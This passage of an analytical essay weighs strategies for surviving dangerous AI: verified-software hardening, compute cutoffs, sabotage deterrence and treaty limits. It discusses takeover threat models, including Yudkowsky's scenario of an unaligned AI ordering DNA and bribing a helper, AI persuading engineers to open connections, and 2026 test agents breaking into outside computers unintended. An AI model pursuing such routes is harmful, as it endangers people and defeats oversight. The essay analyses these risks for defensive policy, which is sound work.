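He was less confident that such defences would be enough against superintelligent AI, and suggested that people might keep up with it by connecting their minds more closely to computers. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he considered it plausible that AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three. He argued that, with so little time, people would have to slow dangerous technologies as well as accelerate good ones.

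His first choice was legal liability, mainly for those who use AI to cause harm. He also considered holding owners liable if an AI took over their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, his fallback was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that needed new signatures every week from three international bodies. Each signature would apply to all such hardware, so the signatories could not keep one company's machines running while stopping another's.

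If a developer lost computing power in the same proportion, a three-month training run would take two and a half years after a 90% cut and 25 years after a 99% cut. Like hardening, the fallback doesn't require anyone to identify the dangerous project, but it does stop people from using their own machines. Whether that is an agreed limit or coercion depends on whether the owners accepted the arrangement. Buterin evidently doubts that defence will always be ready in time, and he wants a way to delay the threat.

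### Was resilience only second best?

Critics of ARIA's change of direction can fairly say that ARIA settled for resilience after losing hope of something better. Ammann herself presents the change as a response to the poor prospects for consensus on gatekeepers. Davidad had already called his 2022 proposal in a sense a compromise, because it would not produce an AI that humanity could happily defer to for ever.

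However, resilience was already part of the 2024 thesis, as the means of reducing the risk from rogue AIs to an acceptable level. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because general-purpose models were learning to do the job, so the cancellation does not count against resilience either. The new aim is also closer to what engineers can prove. One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run even a robot factory that was provably safe by davidad's method, but a firewall is much easier to describe in a world model.

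Without an agreement between rivals to hold back, the programme has less time to build defences. In 2024 Dalrymple hoped that rivals would hold back during this work, for ten years in his main example. Ammann's teams have to do it while other developers carry on, and the progress that makes proofs easier to produce also makes attackers more capable. She treats it as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they do not, her teams may get less help from AI just when they need it most. These problems are not a reason to stop hardening, since the world needs better defences even more if developers will not restrain themselves. But losing the agreement did not make hardening any more likely to succeed.

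### Who gets the defence

Like military alliances, the 2024 plan raises the worry that a defence held by a few gives them an advantage over everyone else. Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure setting under strict non-disclosure agreements, so that dangerous techniques would not spread irreversibly. If the work had succeeded, a single institution in Britain would have decided who could use the techniques, although its board would have had a duty to consider humanity as a whole.

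ARIA has made the remaining programme easier to share by cancelling that part. The general tools will be open-source or permissively licensed by default, though applications may have proprietary or sensitive components. ARIA also hopes to build lasting British expertise. Buterin's emphasis on decentralisation also favours sharing, since people who can run and inspect their own protection depend less on whoever made it.

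Openness also has a drawback. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's tools to train their next models, because a proof checker gives feedback that an AI cannot easily fool. He calls this a win for both sides, since models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. But companies that have accepted no limits would also get more capable AI, which might shorten the time defenders have left.

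Free software protects only those who install and maintain it. Ammann points out that operators already have a backlog of known repairs. ARIA expects to spend about £2.5–3.5 million on each team that builds verified components. Fitting these components to an old water plant will take further money and skilled staff, which many countries lack. Publishing the software would therefore leave poorer countries exposed unless richer ones also paid for installation and upkeep there.

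## The case that hardening is not enough

Even if richer countries paid for every water plant and hospital in the world to run verified software, Yudkowsky would still expect somebody's unsafe AI to kill everyone, because nobody would have stopped the project building it. Bostrom argues more generally that some dangers call for much stronger policing and global government, whatever defenders do.

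### Too weak to stop the next project

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that building a harmless AI doesn't make anyone safer, because it won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leaders all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

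The leader must instead use its AI for a "pivotal act", some large task that prevents the others from building an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". He did not recommend it, because the nanomachines destroying the GPUs would have to hunt for them in a very complicated environment, which would make the machines needlessly hard to align. He thought every real pivotal act lay outside what people consider acceptable to discuss, so he picked one he could truthfully deny advocating. He meant it as a "mild overestimate" of how powerful the AI would have to be. He also uses it to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking whether the same method could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says it often becomes clear that the system is too weak to do this or that its designers could not easily align it.

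Yudkowsky concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Such an act would have to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, using an AI so weak that it was safe whatever its goals. It would also have to be something people can't already do without AI. Yudkowsky has no proof that such an act is impossible, but he sees no reason why one should exist and notes that people have looked for one without success. An AI strong enough for the task would be like a nuclear reactor core, safe only while its operators maintained the right design. Its developers also couldn't practise a task such as burning all GPUs, because other people would notice long before the thousandth failed attempt.

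Verified AI is an attempt to avoid this dilemma, because its safety would come from a proof instead of from weakness. Dalrymple's gatekeeper could in principle approve a very capable system. The argument applies more strongly to the programme's current aim, since a firewall is about as safe as software can be but does not stop any AI project.

Yudkowsky seems too quick to assume that if a weak AI could do something useful enough, people could already do it. Engineers know how to prove small programs free of certain flaws, but they have protected little of the world's software this way because it takes so much expert labour. An AI that only made these proofs far less laborious could change a great deal without doing anything its operators didn't understand.

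The deeper disagreement is whether anyone could survive an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky imagines one that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the results in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Christiano's many modest measures would fail against a superintelligence that can always find a route like this, but they might work against one that first needs years of visible industrial growth. The scenario relies on molecular machines that nobody has built, so it is poor evidence that defence must fail, but defenders can't rule out every such route.

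### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a case for preventive policing and global governance that does not depend on superintelligence. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity hasn't drawn one yet to luck. Humanity also has no way to put a ball back.

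Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch their residents closely enough to reliably prevent serious crimes, and the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, with many actors wanting money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident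 that it is false.

He distinguishes several ways in which a black ball could do its damage:

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors gain strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that escapes retaliation |
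| Type-2b | A great many people gain reasons to do something slightly harmful | Global warming of 15–20°C instead of about 3°C |
| Type-0 | People go ahead in good faith with a technology that carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Unsafe AI could fall under several of Bostrom's types. He classes a race to superintelligence as Type-2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. If AGI became cheap enough for any small group to build, it would be Type-1. A system that everyone wrongly believed to be safe would be Type-0. This could happen with verified AI, since even a cautious and well-coordinated group of governments might go ahead on the basis of a proof that relied on a mistaken world model.

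Bostrom considers milder remedies than policing for a Type-1 vulnerability. Censorship only delays the danger, because other people will rediscover the secret. Punishment doesn't deter those who are willing to die. Even halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation at great cost to themselves, would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5–10%, he estimates, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders, halving changes the outcome in only about 5–10% of cases. A defence that stops half of all attacks has the same limited effect as halving the number of attackers, so a defence must stop nearly all attacks to make a large difference.

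The remaining option is to catch people before they act. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and staff at monitoring stations can question the wearer or send police. At $140 a person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output. But domestic surveillance does not stop a government that has a reason to strike first, and a single state that refused to police its residents could endanger everyone. Bostrom therefore thinks some vulnerabilities also require global governance strong enough to bind states that would rather not cooperate. He doubts that people could wait until the danger was obvious, because they might then have only days, or even hours, to build institutions that take years to develop.

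He thinks a period of vulnerability can end when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage, and he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. But he warns that targeted protection covers only some dangers, may be temporary, and cannot solve the problem where destruction keeps its advantage even after technology has fully matured. His case against relying on hardening is therefore conditional, and he does not show that AI gives destruction this lasting advantage.

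Bostrom also acknowledges that his remedies could do harm. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He reaches no overall verdict. He notes that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to be able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This would be coercive prevention, with most of the features that worried Critch.

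Hanson (2018), responding to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. These doubts matter because the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, as Bostrom accepts.

### How small risks accumulate

Bostrom observes that when many people can each take an action independently, it becomes almost certain, as their number grows, that somebody will. One can apply the same arithmetic to attacks. Suppose people or AI systems make n attempts a year to cause a global catastrophe, and the defences defeat each attempt with probability d, independently of the rest. The chance of getting through T years without a failure is then

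d^(nT)

With five attempts a year and defences that defeat 99% of them, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The table gives the same calculation for better defences, longer periods and more attempts.

| Attempts defeated | 5 a year for 10 years | 5 a year for 50 years | 50 a year for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 78% | 8% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 78% |

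Making the defences ten times better is worth a great deal, but a tenfold rise in the number of attempts cancels the gain.

The risk need not stay the same from year to year. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances of failure in successive years, and the years are independent, the chance of never failing is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The chance of never failing is the product of 1 − p over all years, where p is the risk in each year. It stays above zero only if the yearly risks have a finite sum and no single year brings certain failure. The logarithm of 1 − p is never greater than −p, so the logarithm of the product is never greater than minus the sum of the risks. If the sum grows without limit, the product approaches zero. A risk that starts at 5% and halves every year adds up to 10%, which gives about a 90% chance of never failing. A risk of 5% in the first year, 5%/2 in the second,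 5%/3 in the third and so on also approaches zero, but its sum grows without limit, so failure is certain in the end.

Halving the risk every year is hard if attempts are becoming more common. For small risks, the yearly chance of failure is roughly n(1 − d), the number of attempts times the share that succeed. Suppose attempts start at five a year and double annually, and 1% succeed at first. If defenders halve that share each year, the yearly risk stays near 5%. To halve the risk, they must cut the share by three quarters each year. In the tenth year they would face 2,560 attempts and could let through no more than about one in 26 million. Hardening alone can therefore end the acute risk period only if defence improves faster than attempts multiply, and by a comfortable margin.

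However, surviving forever is a very demanding standard. A constant risk of 0.1% a year makes eventual failure certain, but it leaves a 90% chance of surviving a century, about the same as the chance of surviving forever under the halving risk. People might well find a better solution in that time.

### Dependent attacks and recoverable failures

The formula fits proven defences badly because it treats each attack as an independent chance to get through. If the world model is right, a verified firewall blocks the thousandth forbidden message as surely as the first, but a single attacker who finds a mistake in the model may get through every time. The number of attacks therefore matters much less than whether the modellers missed something.

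Uncertainty about the defences also makes long-run survival more likely than the simple formula implies. Suppose the defences are equally likely to stop 99.9% of attacks or only 98.1%, which averages 99%. The chance of surviving fifty attacks is then about 67%, compared with 61% for a known rate of 99%. The chance of surviving 250 is about 39%, compared with 8%. Nearly all of the chance of surviving 250 attacks comes from the case where the defences stop 99.9%.

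But attackers may learn how a defence works from failed attacks, and an AI can keep searching for things the modellers left out. If everyone uses the same verified operating system, one overlooked flaw may expose all of them together. Defenders also learn from attacks, provided they survive them. The outcomes of attacks are therefore not independent, and this can help either side, so multiplying probabilities can't settle whether hardening is enough.

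The formula also treats the first failure as final, which is wrong for most attacks on infrastructure. A city that loses its electricity can restore it. If only one successful attack in a hundred grew into a global catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first example would rise from 61% to 99.5%.

Whether a single failure could destroy civilisation depends on the technology. Bostrom imagines that five moderately skilled people working for a year could make a small nuclear bomb. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Yudkowsky thinks a misaligned superintelligence is like the pathogen, because one mistake with it would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. If he is right, the ability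 to recover from ordinary attacks would offer little protection against it.

### Routes around the hardened targets

Some routes to catastrophe don't require anyone to break into a computer. If one attempt in a hundred takes such a route and succeeds, the defences can stop at most 99% of attempts, however good the software becomes.

Persuasion is one of these routes, because firewalls are supposed to let ordinary conversation through. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, talked by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points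 on average compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In the last experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, while professional fundraisers persuaded them to give an extra 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. When the experimenters limited AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A website could therefore slow down automated accounts, but it would first have to recognise them, and nobody can impose such a limit on a chatbot that an attacker runs.

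This is still far from evidence that AI could gain power through persuasion. The conversations were with paid volunteers and lasted a median of 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers also point out that people have limited attention and that persuasive AI may not be able to reach its targets. Permanently changing a whole population's opinions would therefore be difficult. But an attacker may need to persuade only one engineer to open a connection, or one auditor to approve a system, and then it hardly matters whether that person changes their mind a month later. The experiments did not test requests of that kind.

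A company or an AI system might also accumulate power lawfully. Suppose a company's AI is so much better than its competitors' that the company can buy those competitors, win most government contracts and pay for political campaigns. Officials may come to depend on the company so heavily that they can no longer regulate it, although it has attacked nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a related danger from the suppliers of persuasive AI, who could choose which positions their models argue for and so gain influence even if all their customers had equal access. Even in Yudkowsky's story of the beaker, the protein company accepts an order and the helper accepts money. Competition law, limits on political spending and checks on who can order biological materials are more relevant to such dangers than verified software.

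Finally, a developer can lose control of its own system, which already has permission to use the developer's computers and so does not need to break in. In 2026, AI agents under test at leading laboratories broke into outside organisations' computers without their developers intending it. Better-protected targets would limit the damage such agents can do. Developers could also build verified barriers around their own models, but hardening does not require this, and a careless developer may not do it.

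### Deterrence by sabotage

If defences will always let something through, governments might try to reduce the number of attempts. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states do this by deterring one another from dangerous AI development with threats of sabotage. Sabotage could mean secretly degrading a training run or physically damaging a data centre. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first.

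In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the reasoning, assuming the United States is in the lead. Whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate the world. China would sooner risk war than accept American domination, and the United States would sooner give up some AI development than fight China. Both countries therefore hold back.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics in AI Frontiers, argues that states cannot rely on a rival's good intentions. Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is plausible, but Wildeford and Delaney question whether the leader would gain so much power. Its lead might stay small, its rivals might steal the model, or they might harden their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate whatever happened. Such hardening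 would make sabotage less necessary, because the country behind in AI would have less to fear.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is also weak. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually tell who is responsible. AI progress is gradual, so a country could advance in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. It might hide its data centres or spread the work among many of them. Sabotage might fail, and the owners could rebuild what they lost. Wildeford and Delaney credit some of these points to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is also about how hard it is to see what a rival has achieved.

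It is also unclear whether a government would dare to carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to take that possibility seriously before sabotaging an American project, and its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

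A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, evidently by one of the proposal's authors, answers that states can draw a clear enough line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The commenter expects this to take months and to be noticeable and possible to disrupt. This answer is reasonable as long as advanced AI needs enormous data centres. It is weaker if a few ordinary-looking ones are enough, or if a government can't tell full automation from heavy use of AI assistants. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the same assumption in this proposal and in Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium, under which signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both plans need a stage of AI development that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI.

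A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why timing matters so much. In a nuclear stand-off, a first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of making the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for a prize of about 12. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth 910. A secure arsenal therefore makes waiting attractive. The model offers no such safety in a race to AGI, because a leader with aligned AGI dominates its rivals completely, and a leader whose AGI is misaligned ruins everybody. This doesn't refute MAIM, which relies on sabotage before the leader has finished. But it does mean that rivals must act early, when they know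 least about how close the leader is.

### What coercion adds to the risk

Hardening can interfere with deterrence by sabotage. A verified operating system published for everyone will protect AI laboratories as well as hospitals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if leading AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The commenter who defended MAIM accepts that hardened AI facilities would make mutual vulnerability harder to preserve. A government that wants both aims would have to protect power stations and hospitals while leaving its most valuable data centres open to attack. This would be hard to justify to the data centres' owners and would make the AI inside easier for criminals to steal.

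Defenders of hardening can also point out that coercion, like defence, is more likely to fail at some point the longer it must continue. Some projects will escape detection, and some attacks on them will fail. *Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced work for a while. Governments might have to repeat the threat for decades, and Bostrom's global institutions would have to remain both effective and decent for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

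Every attack on a foreign project may also start a war. Suppose governments attack five projects a year, stop 99% of them, and run a 1% risk of major war each time. The chance of ten years with neither a war nor a successful project is then about 37%. If hardening also defeats 99% of the projects that get through, the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe rises to 99.5%, but the chance of avoiding war as well is only about 60%, slightly less than hardening achieved alone in the first example. These numbers are invented, and a war that left survivors would be less bad than an AI that killed everyone, but the example shows that a nearly perfect campaign of sabotage could leave the world no safer overall.

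Supporters of MAIM would object that deterrence is meant to make strikes rare. If the threat reduced the number of projects from five a year to one, the chance of avoiding both war and catastrophe would rise to about 90%. War could also break out without the threat. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence would prevent an AI race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. So the comparison depends largely on how often governments would have to carry out the threat. They would probably do so less often if their rivals knew in advance what would provoke a strike and could show that they hadn't done it. Both conditions require some cooperation from the rivals.

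## The case for agreed limits alongside defence

Rivals who tell each other what would provoke a strike, and then show that they haven't done it, are already doing part of what a treaty would require. Supporters of agreed limits want a full treaty, in which the states and companies able to build dangerous AI would accept restrictions on building it, along with inspections and penalties. Defenders would meanwhile harden whatever they can.

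Limits and defences strengthen each other. In the earlier example, with five attempts a year to cause a catastrophe and defences that stop 99% of them, the chance of ten years without a failure was 61%. An agreement that cut the attempts to one every two years would raise it to 95%, and so would improving the defences to stop 99.9% of attempts. Both together would raise it to 99.5%. The agreement could therefore miss an occasional project without making disaster likely.

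### Who would limit what

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants regulation first and defence as a "Plan B". In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he expects even good regulation to miss countries with weak rules, companies in a hurry and criminals. He therefore proposes that a group of democracies fund a network of independent non-profit laboratories to build safe AI that can defend people against rogue AI. If one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have similarly capable systems to defend against it.

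The laboratories' rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance, since that would start an arms race. This only partly answers the worry that an alliance's defences would give it power over everyone else. Bengio also wants the laboratories to keep their methods secret so that attackers cannot design around them, and this secrecy makes it hard for a country outside the group to check that the laboratories are obeying the ban.

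Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "deployment problem" for the choice facing a careful AI developer, which may cause a catastrophe if it rushes or let a less careful developer take the lead if it waits. He hopes that careful developers can work together to contain careless ones. They would avoid racing each other, and once they had safe AI they would deploy it quickly to fix security holes and to compete for the money and allies that a misaligned AI would need. Limits might begin with leading companies promising not to deploy systems that fail certain tests. Investors and recruits would press newcomers to make the same promise, and governments would later write the promises into law and treaties.

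MIRI's governance team would go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train an AI system. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which they estimate took about four times as many operations.

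The coalition would enforce these limits by tracking AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in a week but take two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be slow to break the main rule. Intelligence agencies would search for larger clusters using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips, the coalition would also ban some research. That ban would be harder to enforce, since a new algorithm can fit on one sheet of paper.

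Scher and colleagues do not think defence can replace such a halt. But they would leave existing AI in use, so engineers could keep using it to find flaws and write proofs while the limits were in force.

In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, rivals would check each other's certificates until defences were good enough for the limits to be lifted. The certificates would cover only submitted systems. A state could submit ten compliant systems and train an eleventh in secret, so the scheme would also need something like MIRI's search for chips. It would also need rivals such as China to take part, but Dalrymple's plans for research collaboration favoured countries whose nationals, unlike China's, don't need British security clearance for sensitive subjects.

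### The game behind the 2024 thesis

Dalrymple hoped his programme would make possible a "cooperative Nash equilibrium", in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The appendix that ARIA (2024) published with the thesis contains a game between two players, who could be states or companies. Each chooses either safe design, meaning superhuman AI used only with quantitative guarantees, or mainstream AI without them. A catastrophic accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1.

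A player who wins with mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, compared with 0.6% for one who wins with safe design. However, a player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time. Losing to aligned mainstream AI is worth 0.1 times as much as winning, a fraction ARIA calls β. Losing to a safe developer is worth 99% as much as winning with safe design, because safe developers share their gains.

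Safe design is worth less than 1 because it delays some of the benefits. ARIA assumes that the players get 16.9% of the economic value of unconstrained AI for ten years and all of it afterwards. Discounted at 5.33% a year, an American interest rate at the time, this comes to about 66% of the full value. The row player's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
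|---|---|---|
| **Choose safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Choose mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player that betrays a safe rival wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. The 5% of cases where it loses add about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. If both players choose mainstream AI, each has an even chance of winning, so the average prize is 0.55, and the risk of an accident halves that to 0.275.

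This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both players do best if both choose safe design, but a player that expects betrayal should choose mainstream AI as well. Let q be the probability that the rival chooses safe design. Safe design is the better choice when

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)

This simplifies to 0.15q > 0.20(1 − q), so q must exceed about 57%. A player that gives its rival a 50% chance of cooperating should therefore race. Certificates and chip inspections are valuable because they could raise that confidence to, say, 80%, even if relations between the two sides don't improve.

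### What hardening does to the game

The figures in this part come from putting new numbers into ARIA's formulas to see how hardening might affect an agreement. ARIA did not publish these figures.

If hardening makes it less likely that a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, it lowers p, the accident probability for mainstream AI, and makes betrayal more attractive. Against a safe rival, mainstream AI is worth about 0.95(1 − p) + 0.03, while safe design is still worth 0.66. The two are equal when p is about 34%. Below that, a player does better by betraying a rival it fully trusts, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player races whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. ARIA's chart shows the same change as accidents become less likely, though at a lower discount rate.

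Hardening could also protect whoever loses the race. A country with secure power grids, communications and nuclear forces would be harder for the winner to dominate. If hardening raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, betrayal would do less harm, and the trust needed for cooperation would fall from 57% to about 41%.

Finally, good defences might end the period of restraint sooner. If the players had to wait five years instead of ten, safe design would be worth more, and 40% trust would be enough.

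| | Both safe | Mainstream against safe | Safe against mainstream | Both mainstream | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's figures | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 57% |
| Accident probability 25% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.41 | No amount is enough |
| Loser keeps half (β = 0.5) | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 41% |
| Five years' restraint | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 40% |
| 25% accidents and five years | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 86% |

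The second row shows that hardening can also make an accident more likely. If the players were going to race anyway, hardening halves the chance of an accident from 50% to 25%. But if they were going to cooperate, hardening raises the chance from 0.6% to 25% by tempting them to race. It therefore reduces the overall risk only if the chance of cooperation was below about 51% to begin with. Judging by relations between the United States and China, it probably was, so this result is a poor reason to leave hospitals unprotected. But because hardening can tempt the players to race, they have good reason to negotiate limits before the defences are finished, while both sides still fear an accident.

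### The price of restoring restraint

Penalties could replace the lost fear of accidents as a deterrent. If p is below 34%, a penalty for choosing mainstream AI must be at least about 0.95(0.344 − p) to stop a player from betraying a safe rival. With p at 25%, the minimum is about 0.09, or 9% of the value of winning the race with aligned AI, which would be an enormous fine if that value is close to what AI developers expect.

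Even that would satisfy only a player that was almost certain of its rival's restraint. For 57% trust to be enough again, the penalty would have to be about 0.18. At a penalty of 0.31, a player would choose safe design even if it expected betrayal. Protecting the loser as well, with β at 0.5, would lower these two penalties to about 0.13 and 0.17.

Detection matters just as much. If inspectors catch half of all violations, each penalty must be twice as large as it would be if they caught every one. They also have to catch the violator early, because a state that has already won with aligned superhuman AI may be impossible to punish. A treaty that relied on fines after the event would do little. Cutting off a violator's supply of chips during training would be a more convincing threat.

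The parties could also make restraint more rewarding. ARIA's cooperative equilibrium depends heavily on its assumption that the loser under safe design gets 99% of what the winner gets. If the loser got less than about 49%, betrayal would be the better choice even at the original 50% accident rate. An agreement that froze the leader's advantage and gave the others only inspections would be unlikely to last.

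### What two players leave out

ARIA chose an accident probability of 50% because it was the least confident assumption, not because of evidence about AI. Real players will act on their own estimates, and a government that puts the risk at 10% would want to betray a safe rival unless it faced a penalty of about 0.23, even if nobody had hardened anything. 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* covers the claim that the race to AGI "isn't a coordination failure". Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic. If the leading developers would race even with perfect trust in each other, certificates won't stop them.

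More patient players would lose far less from a ten-year delay. At a discount rate of 1% instead of 5.33%, they would need only 32% trust, and hardening could cut the accident probability to about 9% before betrayal became the better choice. Patient governments could therefore have both strong defences and an agreement, but this would be harder for a company that needed revenue next year.

Cooperation is harder with more players. If one developer with mainstream AI is enough to spoil the agreement, a player facing five independent rivals would need to be about 89% confident in each of them to be 57% confident in them all. On the other hand, while the players in the game choose once and simultaneously, real governments can accept a small limit, see whether the other side keeps to it, and then accept a larger one. Scher and colleagues include a staged version of their agreement for this reason.

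The game also leaves out everyone who isn't playing. An accident that killed the whole population would score 0, just 0.1 worse than losing the race to an aligned rival. Few people would rank those outcomes so close together. A government that answered to its citizens should value avoiding accidents much more than the payoffs imply, which would make cooperation easier.

### Where the talks stand

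As of late November 2026, the United States and China are discussing AI risks but have not agreed to restrict AI development. In September, after prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

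Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned both sides to "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting on 19 November, the two presidents agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement restricts how the two armed forces use AI but not what anyone may build, and Bessent described no inspections or penalties.

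Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the same gathering that he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, over China's objections. Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

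The dialogue is still useful for defence. A prompt warning that an AI system has escaped could save days, and inspectors could use a shared testing method if the parties ever agreed to inspections. But neither would let one government find out what the other is training in secret, so the talks have done little so far to build the trust that cooperation needs.

### The state that never agreed

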